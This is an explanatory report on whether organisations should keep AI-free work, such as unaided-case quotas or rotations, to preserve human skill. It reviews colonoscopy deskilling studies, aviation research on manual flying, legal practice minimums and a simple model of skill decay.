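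It is harder to decide whether patients should have to consent to having their risk scores withheld. In the UK, doctors do not need a patient's consent to use a risk score, and developers do not always need it to train a model on health records. Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding a useful score is different because it serves other people's interests and not necessarily the patient's. But volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained only on volunteers may work badly for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group without consent may be defensible if the patients are not in a vulnerable state and the predicted outcome poses no immediate serious harm, but they warn that it could still damage trust in the health system.

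An office that wants to maintain skill can respect people's wishes more easily, because reviewers can still get useful practice from a slightly unrepresentative set of cases. It can tell everyone about the arrangement, let them opt out, and draw the unaided cases only from those who remain. The comparison between aided and unaided cases stays fair because both come from people who accepted the arrangement, though the results may not apply to those who opted out.

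The Polish study that found lower detection rates after clinics adopted AI was retrospective, as Sánchez notes, so the researchers analysed colonoscopies that had already taken place. Ethics committees often waive consent for such research because it cannot affect the patients' care and contacting them all may be impractical. That reasoning does not justify withholding AI from future patients, which needs its own ethical review.

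### Whether it is wrong to withhold a better tool

If the AI makes decisions more accurate, an organization that sets a quota of unaided cases knowingly gives some people a greater chance of a wrong decision. Researchers running clinical trials can usually answer this objection by pointing out that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues explain that this answer fails for an established risk score, because if the score helps, withholding it puts people at a disadvantage, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it.

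Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to withhold a score can be worse, because a hold-out group limits the harm to its members, while a score that has become inaccurate affects the whole population. Similarly, if reviewers never practise without AI, everyone whose case comes up when the AI fails will face a less capable reviewer. This argument depends on the quota preserving skill and on the AI failing often enough for that skill to matter.

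The later AI check addresses the objection more directly. In a yes-or-no decision, the check will show a disagreement whenever the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong. The remaining harm depends on how well people settle those disagreements. The invented office's reviewers make about ten errors on 100 unaided cases, compared with five on 100 aided cases. If a second reviewer settles the disagreements as well as people did in *Beyond AI advice*, between five and six errors will remain, so the check removes nearly all of the extra harm.

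Cases in a skill quota can be checked against the AI output afterwards, because the reviewer has already done the unaided work and signed the decision. A hold-out group cannot have this check, because doctors who saw the score later might act on it and distort the data again. The check does not help people who are harmed before it takes place, so the office has to exclude urgent and irreversible decisions before it draws any cases.

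## Colonoscopy clinics that mixed aided and unaided procedures

The best field evidence on how doctors perform unaided after AI is introduced comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video live and draws a box around possible growths. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

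Three studies have followed doctors who did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. Unaided detection fell within about three months in Poland but did not decline over three years in Japan. In Norway, it was about the same before and after a period of working with AI.

### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced AI in November and December 2021 for a trial in bowel cancer screening. The equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors had it on some days and not others. The researchers later used the records of patients who had come for reasons other than routine screening to compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They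 left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

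After introducing the AI, the clinics used it on some days and not on others. Of the 1,382 procedures analysed from this period, 734 were aided and 648 were unaided, so the doctors worked without AI 47% of the time, nearly five times as often as under the 10% quota in the invented office. People often mistakenly describe the fall as what happened when the clinics took the AI away. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, makes this mistake. The editorial also reports that the fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, although the study had none.

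This makes the study weak evidence for unaided quotas, though commentators often cite it in support of them. If the doctors were losing skill, doing nearly half of their procedures without AI did not prevent it. If something else caused the fall, the study gives little reason to think that doctors need AI-free sessions.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of aided procedures, about 3 points more than in unaided procedures from the same months but about 3 points less than before the clinics had AI. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already got used to having it. An office that compares its aided and unaided cases could overestimate the benefit in the same way, which is another reason to measure unaided accuracy before introducing AI. But detection may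 also have fallen in both aided and unaided procedures because the patients or the clinics had changed.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free slots to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. However, the additional procedures replaced screening, so the doctors' total workload probably rose much less than the number of procedures in the analysis. A bigger concern is that patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas.

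The measured differences between patients don't explain the fall. After the clinics introduced AI, 45% of the patients examined without it were men, up from 38%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change would have raised the detection rate. But the patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would have lowered it, since doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. When the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction of AI, almost the same as without the adjustment.

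That adjustment was fairly crude, because it divided patients into only two age groups and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result. Sánchez adds that the season or a longer-term trend could have affected it too. The study did not include a group of similar clinics that had no AI in the same months, which would have helped to rule out these explanations.

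Zhou also points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera out. Doctors who hurry this stage find fewer growths. Even data showing shorter withdrawal times would have been ambiguous, because doctors might hurry when the clinic is busy or because the AI has got them used to a quicker look.

The fall also varied widely between clinics. At the clinic with the highest initial rate, unaided detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at the clinic with the lowest it fell only from 21.7% to 20.9%. Without the top clinic, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This may explain why the top clinic's rate fell the most, but it explains the combined fall across all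 four clinics less well.

The secondary outcomes, which critics have also cited, are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, and find this hard to square with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The fall was not significant because the number varies so much between patients that a change of this size could be due to chance.

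Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. If it had also fallen by a fifth, the drop would have been only 0.013, well within the study's margin of error of 0.03 either way, so the study was too small to show whether doctors were missing more of them.

Osmani doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, gives this some support. People's eyes travelled less over the screen when AI was marking growths in colonoscopy videos. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to mark growths might keep searching the same way without it, but could probably recover quickly with a reminder to search the whole screen.

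### A Japanese hospital with AI in half its rooms

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers colonoscopies at one hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so doctors kept doing both aided and unaided procedures throughout. The researchers excluded emergencies, patients with known polyps and patients examined by novices, among others, and matched 2,356 aided patients with 2,356 unaided ones by age, sex, reason for the examination and bowel cleanliness. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors carried out these procedures.

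Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) had told a conference earlier that year, in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, that doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of patients with AI and 32.4% without it. This gap shows how much the AI helped, but not whether anyone's skill changed. To measure that, the researchers used a running score that improves whenever a doctor finds an adenoma and worsens whenever the doctor doesn't. They divided the doctors into two groups, scored separately, by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced.

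Neither group showed a decline in unaided procedures. The doctors with high initial rates had scores better than the acceptable level. The researchers took this as a sign of faster learning, but it is better evidence that these doctors kept up a high rate than that they improved. A running score can keep improving even if a doctor's skill stays the same, as long as the doctor started above the acceptable level. The other doctors' scores stayed between the limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance, which doesn't firmly rule out a decline.

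The analysis also provides little evidence about individual doctors. It covered an average of only 44 unaided procedures per doctor over three years, fewer than the 50 in each block the researchers used to test the scores. A few doctors could have got worse without affecting the group's results much. Ordinary experience or better equipment may also have offset some loss of skill over that time. The editorial in *Endoscopy* described the results as reassuring but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

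Henry and East (2026) raised another doubt in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointing out that doctors in the rooms without AI had found more cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the growths closest to becoming cancer. They suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team gave the figures in a *Reply to Henry and East*: cancers were 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenomas were 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it.

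These appear to be percentages of all the growths found, not of patients. Doctors with AI found more small growths, so the serious ones made up a smaller share. The two groups were the same size and had similar numbers of high-grade adenomas (79 without AI and 72 with it), but the unaided group had about twice as many cancers (31 and 16). The cancers averaged two centimetres across, which makes them hard to miss, and the team thinks the rooms probably received somewhat different patients despite the matching. That would weaken the comparison between rooms, but it would affect the finding about unaided skill only if the mix of patients in the rooms without AI also changed over the three years.

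### Before, during and after AI in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a different schedule. From November 2021 to June 2025, 13 doctors at two hospitals and a private practice in Norway worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase. They were not supposed to switch between working with and without the AI during the middle phase, so the schedule was closer to one long rotation than to a quota.

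The researchers counted a colonoscopy as successful if the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Unlike the adenoma detection rate, this measure doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size. It also leaves out smaller polyps, which account for many of the extra growths found with AI.

Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, the results are compatible with anything from a lasting fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A fall proportional to the Polish one would have been about six points, so the Norwegian results make a lasting loss of that size unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

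AI did not help these doctors find more polyps, which may be why they lost no skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some found its sound signal especially disturbing. If the doctors paid little attention to the AI, they would not have come to depend on it.

The other seven doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. The adjusted results show no difference between the periods before and after AI. The higher unadjusted rate afterwards may partly reflect the mix of patients, because fewer in the last phase had inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors found such polyps much less often in patients with that disease. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The seven doctors were also still learning the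 job, and on average about 17 months passed between their unaided procedures before and after AI, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill.

To reconcile their results with the Polish ones, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors' final unaided procedures came an average of about four months after their aided ones, which would have given a short dip time to pass. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study measured the same doctors both while they were using AI and after they had stopped.

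### The three studies compared

The Norwegian percentages in the table are for polyps of 5 mm or more, and the Polish ones are for adenomas of any size, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Doctors | Share of work unaided while AI was in use | Exposure to AI | Unaided detection before AI | Later unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 47% | about 3 months | 28.4% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
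| Japan: 53, no novices | about half | up to 3 years | at least 25% for some, lower for others | no decline, while still using AI in other rooms |
| Norway: 6 experienced | none planned | about 180 procedures each | 28.3% | 27.2%, after AI use ended |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | none planned | about 90 procedures each | 31.9% | 36.3%, after AI use ended |

The Polish and Japanese doctors did about the same share of their work without AI, but only the Polish doctors got worse, so the share of unaided work cannot explain the difference between the two countries. Initial skill doesn't explain it either, because the Polish clinics with the highest initial rates declined the most, while the Japanese doctors with high initial rates did well.

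Length of exposure to AI is no better an explanation, since the fall came in the study with only three months of AI use. Doctors might do worse at first and then adapt. The Japanese study could have missed such an early dip, but the Polish study ended too soon to show a recovery. The AI may also have had little to do with the Polish fall, in which case there is no difference between the countries to explain.

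### What commentators and the European society recommend

After the Polish study, several commentators recommended sessions without AI. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wrote the commentary published with the study, called for regular practice without AI along with education and guidelines for monitoring performance, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

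van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that some change in skills is natural. When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled work or simulator practice with the AI off, and separate monitoring of aided and unaided performance.

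In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more concerned about trainees, who may never learn to search the bowel systematically. They propose periodic sessions without AI, formal tests of competence, and teaching on growths that are easy to miss. The limited evidence on trainees is more favourable to AI than they suggest. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors in Poland who had trained with and without AI. Those who had trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

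Budzyń and two colleagues replied more cautiously. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real before anyone develops ways to reduce it.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has not asked for AI-free sessions either. Its official position, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, December 2025), makes six recommendations, all based on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies. Doctors should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, and should learn not to rely on it exclusively. Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. The accompanying text adds that a clinic might stop using the AI if it has unwanted effects, and that a period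 without AI might be needed to see what doctors can do alone.

Timing may explain why the curriculum doesn't go further. The experts voted on the recommendations in February 2025, six months before the Polish study came out, and the rules did not allow substantive changes afterwards. Ahmad and Kopylov, who have both called for AI-free sessions, co-wrote the curriculum, as did Yuichi Mori, who worked on all three field studies.

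A clinic that monitors unaided detection instead of scheduling AI-free sessions still needs its doctors to do many procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues advised doctors to track their own detection rates with and without AI, according to The Hospitalist. The Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the months analysed after AI was introduced. With so few, a doctor with a true detection rate of 25% could easily record anything between 10% and 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a doctor would need about 825 unaided procedures before AI was introduced and another 825 afterwards. At the Polish doctors' pace, the second set alone would take about six years. A doctor might notice a very large fall in their own figures, but only a large clinic or a group of clinics can detect one like the Polish fall in reasonable time.

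### Whether these data support AI-free sessions

None of the studies was designed to show whether AI-free sessions preserve skill. That would require comparing doctors who did different amounts of unaided work while using AI, but within each study all the doctors followed roughly the same plan. The Polish doctors got worse despite doing 47% of their work without AI, while the experienced Norwegian doctors, who had no planned unaided work while using AI, did about as well afterwards as before. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if unaided work preserved skill, but the two studies measured unaided work at different times, and the Norwegian doctors may hardly have relied on the AI.

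Supporters of AI-free sessions can argue that the Polish doctors might have lost even more skill without their AI-free days. They can also cite Japan, where doctors did about half of their work without AI for three years and their unaided detection did not decline. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Japanese results would look the same if AI did not harm doctors' skills at all.

A stronger reply is that the Polish clinics held AI-free days to test the AI's effect on screening, not to train anyone. Doctors who miss a growth usually don't find out, so they can repeat the same mistake on every AI-free day. The sessions that Levartovsky and Kopylov propose would include tests and teaching, and might work where ordinary unaided days did not. No one has tested these sessions in colonoscopy, but people in some learning experiments improved more when they were told the right answer, which gives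 some reason to expect that feedback would help.

The studies support AI-free days as a way to measure unaided performance. The Polish clinics could detect the fall in unaided detection only because a trial had switched the AI off on some dates. If they had used it for every patient, they would have seen detection go from 28.4% to 25.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and could not have known how doctors performed without AI.

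Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work under different conditions in a random order. These could show whether AI affects unaided detection if each period is long enough for the effects of the previous one to wear off. To find out whether AI-free sessions help, researchers would also have to vary how much unaided work doctors do while they have the AI. They could randomly assign some clinics to use AI for every patient until a final unaided test, others to switch it off one day in ten or one day in two, and the rest to work without AI throughout. The clinics without AI would show how much detection changes for other reasons, such as the season or a suspended screening programme.

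## Rotating staff through manual work, and how much practice is enough

Rotation groups a reviewer's unaided cases into blocks, whereas a random draw scatters them among aided cases. Each reviewer in the invented office handles about 20 cases a day, so a 10% draw would give each of them about two unaided cases a day. Rotation could provide the same amount of practice as half a day every week, one day every two weeks or one full week in ten. The schedule may affect how much skill reviewers keep, and 10% may not be enough under any schedule. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where regulators and researchers have long worried about pilots who seldom fly by hand.

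### Shifts, days, weeks and rooms

When unaided cases are scattered among AI-assisted ones, a reviewer has usually just checked an AI output and will check another a few minutes later. Habits from assisted work, such as waiting for the AI's box to appear, can easily carry over. A whole day or week without AI gives reviewers time to drop these habits, but they may not decide any cases alone between one such block and the next.

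Shorter blocks of unaided work leave shorter gaps between them. With an hour in every shift, the gap is less than a day, but the office should vary the hour in case the morning's cases differ from the afternoon's. A full day covers more of the ordinary mix of work. A full week also includes tasks that come up only on certain days, but if staff spend 10% of their time on unaided work, the next such week is nine weeks away. If one room has no AI, staff can take turns working in it.

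An office that rotates by the week should stagger the turns. With ten reviewers and a turn every tenth week, one person is always working without AI, and a few others have recently finished a turn. If the AI fails, these reviewers can take the hardest cases. If everyone takes the same week, the whole office will be out of practice at the same time.

### Ten minutes back in control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a very short form of rotation. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed.

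All the groups were poor at noticing failures for the first 40 minutes. One group then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes before returning it to the automation. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring badly did this. Control groups left the engine task to the automation throughout. The two groups that included manual work detected significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes or so.

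This is evidence about attention rather than lost skill, because 40 minutes is too short a time to forget how to read an engine display. The experiment ended too soon to show how long the benefit lasts. It does suggest that a short spell of unaided work within a shift could make reviewers better at catching the AI's mistakes afterwards. A rotation of one week in ten is unlikely to have that effect. An office might also save time by giving extra unaided spells only to reviewers whose checking has got worse, if it can measure that.

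### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

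The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed only 2 of 32 speed targets with both aids off. They did worse with partial help, missing 12 of 32 when they steered by hand but followed the flight director.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight computer, they had to keep track of their position, consult the chart and decide what came next. Only one of the 16 flew the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more when judging where to abandon the landing. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, so forgotten procedures do not explain the errors.

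The researchers also made some instruments fail without warning. When the heading indicator failed, 15 pilots remarked on it, but only 10 checked another instrument and 9 diagnosed the fault. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. Reviewers who practise on the same cases every year could have a similar problem.

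Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their navigation skills by closely following what the automation does, though a correlation among 16 pilots is weak evidence for this. If they are right, reviewers who check AI outputs carefully might keep their skills too.

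The study tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show that anyone's skills had declined. An earlier experiment it describes, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), provides better evidence of decline. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their well-learned control skills but had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures. Deciding an insurance claim is much closer to the cognitive tasks, while spotting a lesion on a scan may fall between the two.

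### Why long experience does not replace recent practice

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a European airline. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each, against 3,400 for the first officers, but they had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, against 16.6 for the first officers. The airline scheduled nearly all of the pilots instead of asking for volunteers, who might have been unusually confident.

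Each pilot had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven captains and two first officers strayed outside the limits for a licence test. That difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviations from the ideal path were also more than twice as large as the first officers', which is harder to attribute to chance. All the pilots had four simulator sessions a year, which did not eliminate the difference.

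The groups differed in more than practice. The captains were 20 years older than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying in theirs.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets to separate the effect of rank from that of type of flying. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total experience or time since flight school. The pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, so other differences between the fleets may have contributed to the results.

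Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend extra training for long-haul crews, or a rotation in which pilots fly in both fleets or move between them more often. They did not test these measures, but their results give an office a reason to include its most senior reviewers in any rotation.

### Advice to fly by hand, and an audit

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, reported an increase in manual handling errors. Its safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in everyday service as well as in training, and suggested doing so when the workload was low. That is sensible with passengers on board, but it means pilots mostly practise in easy conditions.

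Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General looked at how airlines had responded. Its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm it. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed their own data on autopilot use. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew.

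Pilots can say they often fly by hand and still have weak manual skills. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study cited by the auditors, 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group's average scores on manual manoeuvres were below the FAA's standard. Official tests can miss this weakness too. A pilot who evaluated candidates for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can". Practice and skill are easier to check in an office, where software can count the cases each reviewer handles without AI and keep the AI off during a test.

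A 2013 rule requires US airlines to cover more manual flying in training, including arrivals and departures flown by hand. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. For everyday flying, the newest guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). It says airlines should identify appropriate opportunities for manual flight and every pilot should be fully capable of flying by hand. The FAA lists this guidance as active, but it is not binding.

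### Legal minimums for practice

Some jobs have a legal minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots, and federal rules also set a minimum for doctors who read mammograms.

| Job | Minimum | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | 4 to 5 hours a week |
| Airline pilot | three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the preceding 90 days | one of each a month |
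| Doctor reading mammograms | 960 examinations in the preceding 24 months | 9 a week |

A reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise handling specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary.

These numbers are poor guides for an office that uses AI, because they set how much of the job people must do, but not how much they must do unaided. A doctor can meet the mammography minimum with software marking every image, so the rule does not show that nine unaided readings a week are enough.

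The evidence behind the numbers is also thin. Gan and Gan cite no experiment that led to seven shifts or three landings. The studies of airline pilots support requiring recent practice, but not the three-landing minimum in particular. The long-haul captains in the 2014 study landed about ten times per 90 days, more than three times the US minimum, and a quarter of them still strayed outside the licence limits.

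The US limits on how long pilots can go without flying have a clearer link to research. Pilots can go almost two years and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which takes more thinking. Casner and colleagues think the 1971 experiment influenced this difference. But pilots in that experiment had already lost much of their cognitive skill when they were tested after four months, so it does not show that six months is safe.

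### A simple model of skill

A small model helps to compare schedules. It treats skill as a stock that drains away and that practice refills:

next week's skill = surviving share of this week's skill + new practice

Suppose a reviewer loses 5% of their skill each week and gains one unit from each unaided case. With ten unaided cases a week, skill settles at 200 units, because 5% of 200 is ten, which equals the weekly gain.

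Now suppose the reviewer does 100 unaided cases every tenth week and none in between. About 60% of the skill present after one block remains ten weeks later (0.95¹⁰), and the next block adds 100 units. Skill after a block is therefore 100 ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 249 units if the 60% is left unrounded. Nine weeks later it has fallen to 157. The table shows how end-of-week skill varies under several schedules, all averaging ten unaided cases a week.

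| Schedule | Unaided cases per block | Highest skill | Lowest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases every week | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| One day every second week | 20 | 205 | 195 |
| Two days every fourth week | 40 | 216 | 185 |
| One week in ten | 100 | 249 | 157 |
| Two weeks in twenty | 200 | 304 | 121 |

Average skill is 200 in every row, but the schedules differ in how far a reviewer's skill may have fallen when the AI fails. If the office needs at least 180 units from everyone, only the first three schedules meet that requirement.

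The 5% weekly loss is an assumption. At that rate, a reviewer who doesn't practice loses half of a skill in about 13 weeks. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites research that implies half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills, a wide range that includes the 5% rate. If it took about six months to lose half the skill, the weekly loss would be around 2.5%, and a reviewer could hold 200 units with five cases a week. If it took a month, the loss would be about 15% a week, and holding 200 units would take 30 cases a week.

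In the model, a reviewer who decided all 100 weekly cases alone would have 2,000 units of skill, so a 10% quota eventually preserves only a tenth of it. Someone who starts at 2,000 units when the AI arrives still has about 1,100 after three months and 325 after a year. An office that tests its reviewers after three months and finds them in good shape could easily conclude, wrongly, that its quota is sufficient.

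### What the model leaves out

A reviewer who loses nine-tenths of the units need not become a bad reviewer, because the model does not include how units translate into accuracy. If the first few hundred units make most of the difference, a reviewer could lose the rest and hardly get worse. Setting a minimum number of cases makes sense only after the office has tested people without AI to find out how accuracy changes with practice.

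Another assumption in the model is that aided cases provide no practice. If an aided case gives even a fifth as much practice as an unaided one, the 90 aided cases each week add 18 units, compared with 10 from the unaided cases. Making reviewers think harder about their aided cases, for example through two-step review, might then preserve more skill than doubling the quota.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers learn the same amount from every unaided case. They probably learn less from the hundredth case in a week than from the tenth, which is a disadvantage of long blocks. But they may also learn less from the first case after a switch from aided work than from the next few, because they are still adjusting, which is a disadvantage of scattered cases. The table shows how average skill changes under each assumption. In the middle column, the gain grows with the square root of the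 week's cases, scaled so that ten cases still add ten units. In the last column, the first case after each switch adds half a unit.

| Schedule | Average skill if later cases in a week teach less | Average skill if the first case after a switch teaches less |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scattered cases every week | 200 | 100 |
| One day every second week | 141 | 195 |
| One week in ten | 63 | 199 |

Both assumptions are plausible, and they favour opposite schedules. One day every second week works reasonably well under either and keeps the gaps between practice days short, so it is a sensible starting point for an office with no data of its own.

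A reviewer with 20 years of experience may lose skill more slowly than a recent trainee, and people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. An office can estimate its own rate of loss by testing reviewers without AI at intervals and measuring how much of each earlier score they retain, after allowing for practice between tests. Gan and Gan warn that this takes many cases. In their example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases could not detect the loss over one period, so an office would have to wait longer between tests or combine the results of several reviewers.

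### Practice before the AI fails

If reviewers lack the skill to take over, training that starts after the AI fails may come too late. Gan and Gan use the same kind of model to calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve. Suppose it needs one unit of skill whenever the AI is down, keeps 90% of its skill from one period to the next, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. It then has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372 units, because a single unit would fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73 before the training takes effect.

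In the invented office, with its 5% weekly loss, reviewers who need 150 units during a failure would have to start with 215 (150 ÷ 0.95⁷) if new training first helps after eight weeks. Ten unaided cases a week would leave them slightly below that. A reviewer nine weeks past a full-week block would have only 157 units and would drop below 150 within a week.

This calculation assumes that the failure provides no practice. Gan and Gan note that the reserve can be smaller if manual work during the failure maintains skill. In the simple model, a reviewer who has to decide all 100 weekly cases alone gains 100 units in the first week. The reserve therefore matters most in the first few days and for rare kinds of cases that may not come up for weeks.

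How much skill is enough also depends on the standard the organisation sets. In Gan and Gan's model, catching 90% of errors takes about 3.4 times as much skill as catching 50%, when reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound cases. If the organisation lets them wrongly flag 20% while the AI is down, the skill needed to catch 90% of errors falls by about half. An organisation could therefore keep a smaller reserve of skill if it plans to send more cases for a second look when the AI is down.

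Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three features of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must catch, not on hours. This seems right, since you can't tell from a count of cases alone whether anyone is still good at the job.

### Why a better AI can lead to less practice

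In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation drops practice when the benefit no longer justifies the cost. The cost is the same however good the AI is, but the benefit shrinks as the AI improves. A more skilled reviewer can catch a good share of the many errors a weak AI misses, but a strong AI misses so few that extra skill makes little difference until the AI fails.

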